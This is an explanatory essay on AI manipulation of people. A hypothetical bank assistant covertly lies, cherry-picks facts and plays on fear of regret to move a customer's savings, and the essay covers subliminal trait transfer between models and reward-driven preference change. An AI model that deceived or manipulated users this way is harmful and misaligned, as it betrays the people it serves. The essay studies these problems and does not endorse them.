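# How AI systems could manipulate people, and why human minds can be changed

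## What it means to change another mind

An AI system manipulates people when it changes what they believe, want or do by bypassing their judgement. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study this, and most of their work concerns two kinds of system. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A recommender system picks the next video, post or advertisement that a website user sees. The worry about manipulation is much older than either. People take their beliefs and goals from their surroundings and from one another, and revise them throughout their lives, so anyone who controls part of those surroundings has some influence over their minds. Researchers disagree about how strong that influence is and whether AI makes it stronger.

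### A conversation about money

Suppose Ines has $1,000 to invest and asks the assistant in her bank's app where to put it. She leans towards a steady fund. The bank earns more from a riskier fund and has given the assistant hidden instructions to move customers into that one. The assistant is friendly and well informed. It asks about her plans, says that people her age often regret their caution later, and describes the riskier fund's record as better than it was. Ten minutes later, she puts all $1,000 into the riskier fund.

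Up to three things about Ines have changed. She may now believe that the risky fund will earn more over the next five years. Her preferences, meaning what she wants or values as distinct from what she believes, may also have changed. This morning she wanted protection against a bad year, and now she may care more about the chance of a large gain. Her behaviour has changed too, since she has moved the money.

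Any of these can happen without the others. Ines might move the money with her beliefs unchanged, because she wanted the conversation to end. She might accept every word and leave the money where it was. Or she might expect the same returns as she did this morning but mind losses less. This last change is the hardest to detect, because from outside her transfer looks the same as one caused by a false belief. Experimenters therefore have to decide what to measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with a finance task much like Ines's case, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recorded belief and behaviour separately.

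False beliefs and changed preferences also need different remedies. An accurate table of past returns would correct a false belief about the fund, but no table would correct a preference for risk. If Ines has come to like risk and somebody shows her the instructions, she may well answer that the bank did her a favour.

### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about Ines, and about everyone else who talks to such systems, runs like this:

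1. People learn their beliefs and goals, and can revise them at any age.
2. Whoever controls part of a person's surroundings can bring such revisions about.
3. AI systems can do this at least as well as people can, and to many more people.
4. Some AI systems will do it, because someone instructs them to or because training rewards it.
5. People and institutions may not notice, or may not correct it in time.

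Step 1 alone is harmless, since it also describes how people learn. Step 2 makes it worrying, and how worrying depends on the size of the share. For example, Ines's bank controls only one screen, and she can still ask her brother.

Step 3 makes a claim about skill and a claim about reach. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, and that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. The claim about skill is less firm than the claim about reach, because an experiment holds its participants' attention, whereas Ines can close the app at home.

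Step 4 can happen directly or indirectly. The bank did it directly, by writing an instruction. It can also happen indirectly through reward, the score that training teaches an AI system to increase. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender system whose score rises with users' engagement. Such a system may nudge users into long video series, because people who have already spent hours on a series tend to continue whether or not it interests them. Nobody at the company has to think of this. Step 5 determines how much the other steps matter, because if Ines finds out next week, she can move most of the money back.

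There are three views of the argument, and they differ over different steps. According to one, AI systems will be driven to change what people want. Its defenders accept all five steps and reject only the comforting reading of step 4, that manipulation requires a culprit such as Ines's bank. They argue that rewarding a system for people's reactions is enough to lead to manipulation, because changing people is one way to get better reactions.

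Sceptics answer that people are hard to sway. They can grant step 1, but they dispute steps 2 and 3. People check what others tell them before they accept it, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Controlling a screen therefore gives little control over a mind, and people check a more fluent speaker in the same way. Sceptics also doubt step 5, because people who check what they hear will notice a lot.

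The remaining view is that everyday use changes people without anyone intending it. Its defenders dispute step 4 and think the argument works without it. They believe that if enough people take their advice and wording from the same few systems every day, those people will change even if nobody tells a chatbot to change them and training doesn't reward it. On this view, whether a chatbot out-argues a person (step 3) matters less, and step 5 matters more, because people have no reason to look for a change that nobody intended.

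### Four directions of influence

Influence is any effect that one agent has on what another believes, wants or does. Either agent can be a machine, provided that "believes" and "wants" can refer to stable patterns in a machine's output.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) uses Shakespeare's Iago as a prime example of a manipulator. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, a move that doesn't require him to say anything false.

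People influence AI systems through instructions and training. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers use the system prompt, text placed before the conversation, to tell a language model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This instruction works as long as it remains in the prompt. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and those changes remain after the instruction is removed.

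The same experiment also shows that one AI system can influence another. The researchers ask the cat-loving model, the teacher, to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and they throw away any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The lists never mention cats, but when the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers enthusiastically that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

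The effect is less worrying if it is fragile, and Nief and colleagues found that it was. It disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that needs less computation because it freezes the model and trains a small add-on, and then only if the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with the most effective add-on size, the figure was 50.4% with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. The effect could still be strong, since a different system prompt, used in both training and testing, raised the figure to 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's commercial models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works, so outsiders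 cannot check whether the same explanation holds there.

Ines's case illustrates the direction from AI to person, and Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to it in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people scenarios with four options each, one good for the person and three harmful, and had them rate the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One version of the agent tried to help, a second had a hidden objective to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. In scenarios about purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the agent with only the hidden objective, compared with 28.3% after talking to the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, without explaining the difference.) Adding the list of tactics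 did not raise the rate, which was 59.6%.

The purchases were hypothetical, and people don't have deep convictions about a product they have just heard described, so the figures show how easily loosely held preferences move. They are much weaker evidence about decisions involving savings. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those who had talked to the agent with the hidden objective called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. When the agent also had the list of tactics, the share who mentioned one rose to 28.9%, so the tactics may have made its motive easier to notice. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

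Different directions of influence can also combine. The bank influenced the assistant, which influenced Ines, so it is harder to say who, if anyone, manipulated her.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuasion is influence by reasons or evidence that the other person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or method, or by exploiting a weakness in how the person judges. Coercion leaves the target with only one acceptable option, and nobody did that to Ines. Philosophers mostly accept these distinctions. But a great deal of human conduct lies between open argument and threats, including flattery, nagging, guilt trips and well-chosen emphasis. Philosophers disagree about which of it counts as manipulation and what the manipulative kinds have in common.

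Manipulation can work through the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Ines thought about returns, her age and regret, and the assistant's method depended on her doing so. This is central to the account of Massimo Renzo, one of the philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in whose view a manipulator uses the target's reasoning for the manipulator's own ends. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason, taken literally, fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them, and the entry remarks that popular imagination wildly exaggerates the power of both.

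A looser version is that the target doesn't notice the manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. The assistant's behavior fits this definition, because Ines knew it was advising her but not for what purpose, and its remark about regret targeted a weak point. But requiring manipulation to be covert excludes some behavior that most people would call manipulative, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone without hiding the pressure or its purpose.

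On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind. The obvious example is a false belief, but an emotion can also be faulty if it does not suit the situation, and so can attention if it settles on the wrong thing. Ines's assistant induces all three. She has a false belief about the fund's record, her fear of regret is exaggerated, and she is no longer thinking about the bad year that worried her this morning. Philosophers disagree about whether the state must be faulty in the manipulator's own view or faulty in fact. This distinction is minor for human manipulators but matters a good deal for chatbots, because only the factual standard lets us apply the account without first deciding what the chatbot believes.

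On one account, manipulation is a kind of pressure, such as nagging, that is stronger than argument and weaker than coercion. An early example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent, is a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient gives in without being convinced. Ines felt little pressure, so the account mostly does not fit her case. It would fit if the assistant had told her that the offer closed at midnight, or had sounded hurt when she hesitated. This is not a serious objection to the account, because most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

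Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, argues that manipulators pick whatever works and are indifferent to whether it shows the other person any reasons. More exactly, manipulation is purposeful influence in which the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Ines's assistant easily fits this definition. It was instructed to move customers, and it would have mentioned regret whether or not regret was a good reason for someone in her position. To test for manipulation, Klenk suggests comparing the means the influencer used with the means they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons.

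Some philosophers have tried to combine these accounts. The simplest way is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers the examples but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Robert Noggle (2025) proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, since trickery produces a faulty state of mind and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives up on defining manipulation. He argues that it is a cluster of features, such as hiddenness and the exploiting of vulnerabilities, none of which is necessary. On his account, cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees.

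The assistant's conversation with Ines counts as manipulation on nearly any account, because it involves a lie and a hidden instruction. In a second version of the conversation, everything the assistant tells her is true. It reports the risky fund's three best years and the rate at which inflation eats into savings, but leaves out the year in which the fund lost half its value. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

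The verdict is the same as before on the covert-influence account, because the instruction is still secret, and on Klenk's account, because the assistant chose its facts for their effect. The trickery account still applies, but less directly. Each of Ines's beliefs about a particular year is true, but her overall picture is false and her attention is on the wrong years. If deception is defined narrowly as planting false beliefs by making false statements, the assistant did not deceive her, because every line of the transcript would pass a fact-check.

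In another version of the case, the assistant mentions the bad year too. Perhaps the bank has found that customers who hear a fair summary trust the app more, and that enough of them then choose the risky fund to make the policy profitable. Klenk discusses a similar case from Moti Gorin, in which a politician uses sound arguments only because they win votes. The bank's conduct is no longer manipulation on the trickery account, but it still is on the indifference view, because the bank would switch to nonsense if nonsense sold better. It is hard to see what Ines could complain about here except the bank's silence about its commission, and condemning the conversation anyway seems to mean judging the bank's character rather than what it did to her. The indifference view is more plausible, though, when the influencer is a machine that talks to millions, because the machine will behave well only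 as long as good behavior scores well. Klenk himself warns that the view might classify nearly every generative AI system as a manipulator.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues ask where an AI system falls on four axes instead of offering another definition. They also explain what makes each axis hard to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. More precisely, in a diagram of causes linking the system's decisions to its reward, the system has an incentive to control a feature of a person if a path from the decisions to the reward passes through that feature. If Ines's bank had retrained the assistant on completed transfers, the path would run from the assistant's words through her beliefs to the transfer, and then to the reward. But in fact the bank only wrote an instruction, and training rewarded following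 instructions. An incentive does not prove that a system acts on it, and a system can behave manipulatively without one, for example by imitating the manipulators in the novels it learned from. A recommender can't make someone an addict with a single video, but a system whose reward counts months of use can influence a person over that whole period.

On this scheme, a system intends an effect if we can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning towards some objective, whether or not it has an inner life. A practical test is whether it adapts. Suppose Ines says that talk of regret doesn't sway her. An assistant that drops the subject and finds another argument for the same fund is behaving like a planner, while one that repeats itself may just be reciting sales talk. Carroll and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or on how much of it should count.

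Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. She may know some things about the system and not others. Ines knew that she was talking to her bank's software, but did not know its instructions. Few people know how any such system works, so in one sense all of them are covert. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. This overlooks cases like the parent who buys the phone after a week of nagging, who knew about the influence, never agreed to it, and could have refused at any time.

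The assistant harmed Ines if she would have been better off had it not acted as it did. In her case that depends on the market. If the risky fund does well, the bank's lie will have made her money, though nobody could have known this on the day. The comparison also needs a baseline, because without the assistant she might have followed an advertisement or her brother, or done nothing, and people's wishes change over five years anyway. Every choice of baseline involves a judgement about which changes are good. Legislators often still want harm in the definition. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

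None of the axes measures truth, so the version of the conversation in which every statement is true scores almost the same as the original on incentive, intent and covertness, and may score the same on harm. That seems right, and it means that checking a chatbot's statements for accuracy, though useful, doesn't measure manipulation.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

People usually assume that manipulation requires a manipulator with a goal. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) tests this assumption with an imaginary algorithm at Instagram. An engineer builds it to show people what interests them, measured by viewing time and clicks. It ends up showing everyone extremist videos next to advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified onlookers keep watching. The engineer didn't intend this, and the algorithm seems to have no intentions,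 which leaves open whether anyone has manipulated the viewers.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that "manipulation" is the wrong diagnosis for much algorithmic selection of content, because the standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude and much of this selection involves neither. He concludes that a different account has to explain what is wrong with the influence, not that the influence is harmless.

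Another definition drops the requirement and counts behaviour as manipulative if it tends to bypass people's reason and this tendency helps explain why the behaviour exists. The Cardiff University post adds the second condition because the first alone would include too much. In the post's example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is flooded with the desire to drink. The sight bypasses Daniel's reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him, because the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way. The algorithm, by contrast, shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

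Klenk reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to function instead of intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever any particular designer intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the milder views that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word, or that the manipulation should be attributed to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

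The strict requirement would exclude even some manipulation by humans. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form any elaborate plan. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are plainly a way of making the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan can manipulate her family, then manipulation doesn't require conscious intention, and the lack of it in a machine doesn't settle whether the machine manipulates. Another advantage of the view that looks at why the behaviour exists is that researchers can investigate it. Engineers can look up what a system's training rewarded, and experimenters can change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes too.

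The difficulty also arises in Ines's case. The bank wrote down its intention, but it intended only the sale. The assistant came up with the line that people like her regret their caution, and nobody at the bank chose to say that to a woman of her age. Marcia Baron, writing about human manipulators, holds that the intent manipulation requires is only to aim at getting someone to do what one wants and to be reckless about the means. On that standard the bank manipulated Ines, even though it didn't know what means the assistant would use.

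## Why people's beliefs and goals change with their surroundings

Ines believes that inflation is real, that her bank has a licence and that her birthday is in March because other people told her, and she has never checked. Philosophers call this testimony, and it supplies most of what anyone knows about history, medicine, foreign countries and the first few years of their own life. She could check some of what she has been told, but only by relying on more testimony, such as a price index that someone else compiled.

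Nobody could learn this much without being open to influence. A learner's beliefs have to depend on the evidence she receives, so whoever supplies the evidence has some control over her beliefs, even if she reasons well. Suppose Ines thinks the two funds are equally likely to do better, and that financial assistants recommend the better fund 80% of the time. If her bank's assistant recommends the risky fund, then by the ordinary rules of probability she should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 80%. But the assistant recommends the risky fund to everyone, so its advice carries no information about which fund is better. Ines reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate of the assistant's reliability, and she would have stayed at 50% if she had known that it gives everyone the same advice.

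People could protect themselves by believing less of what they hear, and they do vet their sources to some extent. But anyone strict enough to reject every lie would also reject many truths, because lies and truths often look alike to someone who can't check them.

Goals are open to influence for a related reason. People learn goals such as becoming a cellist or retiring at sixty from their families, friends and jobs, and anyone who couldn't learn new goals would keep those of a toddler. Some version of step 1 is therefore true almost by definition. We need experiments to find out how much a given influence changes people, and whether whoever applies it can choose the direction of the change.

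### Belief

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. Each participant sat with six to eight strangers who were secretly working for Asch. On some trials the strangers all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. The 123 participants made errors on 36.8% of those trials.

The result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people from the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also had the confederates agree on an answer to each of five political questions, and varied that answer between groups. 72% of participants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the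 confederates said that they should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

However, these experiments record what people say in front of others. Someone can see which line is right and still name the wrong one to avoid a scene, which changes her behaviour without changing her belief. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, errors fell to about a third of the usual rate, and a single confederate who gave the right answer reduced them even further. The participants in Bern also gave their political answers aloud, and Franzen and Mader acknowledge that many of them may have given little thought to the general questions they were asked.

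Some conformity involves a change of belief, which can be sensible. Franzen and Mader describe a small 1996 experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues paid people for accuracy on eyewitness tasks. The money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but raised it when the task was hard. People who want the right answer and can't see it for themselves have good reason to listen to others. Discussion can also change more minds than reading. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38% of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% of those who read information against their opinion. The experiment had only 58 participants, and those in the discussion heard arguments as well as feeling pressure, so its results don't show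 how much each contributed.

Other people can influence even what someone remembers of their own past. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 students four stories each about their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of the stories, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the student got lost in a shopping mall at about five and an elderly woman rescued them. After a written exercise and two interviews, about a quarter of the students seemed to remember the invented event.

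*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes later work on this finding. In 2023 Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people, and their coders judged that 35% had a false memory, mostly a partial one. But only 14% of the participants said they remembered the event, while another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Andrews and Brewin then went back to the transcripts and found that about half of the supposed false memories contained details of some other, possibly real, occasion, and that many left out most of the invented story. They concluded that the true rate might be as low as 4%. Loftus, Murphy and others replied that genuine memories are also full of borrowed details. They also cited studies in which researchers had planted memories of much less likely events. In one, half of 20 participants came to report at least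 a partial memory of a balloon ride after seeing a doctored childhood photograph.

The rate of full false memories is therefore uncertain and probably low. The 52% matter more for the argument about influence. They took a relative's word for something that supposedly happened when they were five, as everybody does about their early childhood. The experiment worked by corrupting a source they had good reason to trust. *Unringing the bell*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that explaining the trick afterwards easily undid the change for most of them, though according to Drouin and colleagues three participants still believed they had been lost.

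Anyone, not just a trusted relative, can make a claim more believable by repeating it. In the 1970s, Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of obscure statements on several occasions, weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts that people gave repeated statements higher ratings than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation is that familiar claims are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. They presumably learn to do this because ease and truth often do go together.

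Repeating a statement usually makes it seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group, and it lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.) If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, and only 0.10 when participants had judged a statement's truth on first seeing it. When the first showing came with some sign that the statement was false, repetition on average made it seem less true. Further repetition strengthens the effect only slightly.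 *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, but the second showing added the most.

People's existing opinions do not fully protect them from the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect among people who already reject the claims. But a claim can become somewhat more believable without people coming to believe it, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

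### Preference

Preferences are harder to study, because there is no record against which to check what Ines wants. Researchers have mostly looked for people who contradict themselves instead. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

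In one set of experiments, people considered a safe bet and a long shot, each with an average return of about $3.95. They often took the safe bet when choosing between the two, but usually put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. A likely explanation is that people focus on the prizes when setting a price and on the odds when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were careless, so they repeated them with more controls in 1979 and found the same pattern.

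Someone who picks the safe bet but puts a higher price on the other has no single underlying ranking of the two. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind. This gives the questioner some influence over the answer. The bank's assistant could ask Ines which fund would let her sleep better, or it could ask what each would have earned her since her last birthday. But this influence is limited. The two bets were worth almost the same, and no wording will make many people prefer a guaranteed $4 to a guaranteed $400.

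In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

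The trick works on political opinions as well as on trivial choices about faces. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried it during a Swedish general election. They secretly changed people's survey answers to fit the opposite political camp, then asked people to explain the altered answers. Participants noticed at most 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the resulting overall score. Afterwards, 48% were open to switching between the left and right coalitions, whereas ordinary polls had put the share of such voters at 10% at most.

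Later studies make this look less dramatic. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina, which did not change voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily". The best evidence for a longer effect comes from an experiment that Thomas Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018. Attitudes moved towards the altered answers and were still different a week later. The shift was larger among people who had made up arguments for those answers. A mistaken belief about one's past views can therefore change one's current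 views. An assistant with a long memory could exploit this by telling Ines, falsely, that last month she called herself a risk-taker.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, described a slower kind of change in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. They form without the person noticing, not through a deliberate decision to want less. To tell them apart from wants that come from learning, he suggests checking whether they reverse when the old options return. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she has learned what cities are like, she will still prefer the city after moving back, so a preference that reverses as soon as she is home was an adaptation.

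Elster offers an argument and historical examples but no measurements to compare with the other findings. But if he is right, people's satisfaction is poor evidence that nobody has manipulated them. For example, if Ines's bank removed the steady funds from its app, she might not miss them after a few years and would then say in a customer survey that she was satisfied.

### Behaviour

It is often easier to change what people do than to change their beliefs or preferences. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or making them much more expensive. The best-known kind is the default, which is what happens to people who do nothing. Employers who enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they object get far more savers than employers who wait for staff to sign up. A suitable default would have left Ines's bank with little need for the conversation.

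Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of repetition on belief. They saw signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and not others, but judged it moderate.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it to be severe. They used a method that combines several models of how results go missing and gives the most weight to the models that best predict the published data. Most of the effect vanished:

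| Kind of nudge | Average before correction (SD) | Average after correction (SD) | After correction, most precise estimates only (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as simpler labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The paper's title is easy to overinterpret. Maier and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all nudges together the factor was 0.95, so the data were about equally likely whether or not there was an average effect. The evidence of no average effect was strong for information nudges, moderate for assistance nudges and inconclusive for structure nudges. When the analysis included only the most precise estimates, the overall evidence weakly favoured an effect. They also found that results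 varied widely between nudges, so some may work even where the average effect is zero.

That variation makes any single average hard to interpret. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, uses the 0.43 figure to argue against averaging such different studies. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) would rather find out when and where particular nudges work, and they exempt defaults from the claim in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but that estimate is based on 14 effects and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

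A better way to avoid publication bias is to look at a set of trials that includes the failures. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full record of two nudge units that run trials for governments in the United States, covering 126 trials and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. An effect of 1.4 points is small, but it may be well worth having for an organisation that reaches millions of people.

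*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, concludes that a nudge works about as well when people know about it, but works better when they already wanted the option. If that is right, a default may get Ines to save, which she has been meaning to do for years, but may do much less to get her to gamble.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Most of these changes are small, short-lived or about matters on which people had no firm view. Door-to-door canvassing provides better evidence that one person can durably change another. However, in May 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a widely reported study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green of canvassing on same-sex marriage. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied the accusations against him but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

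Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, then tested the method properly. They randomly assigned voters in Miami to a conversation about transgender people or, as a placebo, one about recycling. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes, and the canvassers argued little. They asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The voters also answered a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. Those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 0–100 scale than those who had talked about recycling, and still reported greater acceptance three months later.

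The results on policy are less convincing. The two groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination after three days or three weeks, as *Post-treatment problems* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, also notes. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. A difference of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale then appeared at six weeks. They had registered this reasoning before the six-week survey, which counts in their favour, but they had already seen two null results. A further test, in which they showed both groups an advertisement attacking such laws, is more impressive. Support fell in both groups, but by three months the effect of the advertisement had disappeared, and the voters who had talked about transgender people were still more supportive of the law.

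Later, larger trials have repeated the finding, with smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman describe three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. Adding a non-judgmental exchange of stories changed attitudes for at least four months, by 0.08 standard deviations. Their 2023 paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found evidence that hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group helps, whereas the canvassers in Miami had concentrated on the voters' own memories. The method has also had some success on race and policing, although *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) warns that it "is not a panacea". A preprint, *Deep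 canvassing using AI*, reports that a conversation led by an AI system reduced prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations, measured straight afterwards.

These experiments show that adults' attitudes towards other groups can change. All of them tried to make people more tolerant, so they are weaker evidence of what a canvasser with different aims could do. Many voters probably already believed in treating people fairly, and the conversation may have worked by connecting that belief to a group they hadn't thought about much. Few researchers would get permission to test whether a friendly ten-minute conversation could also make tolerant people hostile.

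### Brainwashing

The Korean War suggests that even captors with complete control over their prisoners' surroundings cannot choose what those prisoners believe or want. The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe Chinese Communist methods, and it caught on during the war, when American prisoners signed false confessions and made broadcasts for the other side. Their captors controlled their food, sleep, company and news, in some cases for years. When the war ended, only 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while more than 3,500 returned. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed many of those who came back, found that prisoners had collaborated a good deal but very few had been converted.

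Other attempts did no better. In its MKUltra programme, the CIA spent about two decades looking for drugs and techniques to control minds but never found a reliable one. In the 1970s many parents and newspapers accused the Unification Church of brainwashing its recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended the Church's London workshops in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years.

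None of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, and the numbers leave out any prisoner who went home with different beliefs and kept quiet about them. But if total control over a person's surroundings reliably produced conversion, the record would show many more converts. Captors mostly got obedience that lasted as long as they were there to enforce it.

### Any change, or a chosen one?

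Step 1 of the argument is certain, including the claim that people can revise their beliefs and goals at any age. Many experiments used students, but the Miami voters were adults of all ages, and Ye and colleagues cite work that found the effect of repetition in people aged 5 to 80.

The experiments do not show that whoever controls a person's surroundings can choose what that person ends up believing or wanting. Most of them pushed people in only one direction, usually one they already had some reason to go in, such as a relative's word or an existing liking for the option. The best evidence for such control comes from the studies that pushed people both ways. Franzen and Mader's groups moved political answers up or down depending on what the confederates said, and Hall and colleagues moved Swedish voters towards whichever side they had started out against. But in both cases the researchers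 measured the answers on the spot. A fair test would push participants towards a position picked at random, even if they found it repellent, and check months later whether they still held it.

People thought of all these techniques and tried them a few at a time. A machine that trains on millions of choices might find better ones, so more may be possible than people have managed so far. A manipulator also rarely needs to be able to convince someone of whatever it likes. Ines's bank only had to move $1,000 from one respectable fund to another, when she had no firm view about either.

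## The view that AI systems will be driven to change what people want

Suppose Ines's bank deletes the hidden instructions and trains its assistant on customer satisfaction instead. Customers rate the assistant after each conversation and again a few months later, when they have seen how their money is doing. The assistant can get a good rating from Ines by finding a fund that suits her, or by changing what she wants until she is happy with whatever fund she has. Nobody at the bank asked for the second method, but training strengthens any behaviour that raises the ratings, and the ratings don't show which method the assistant used.

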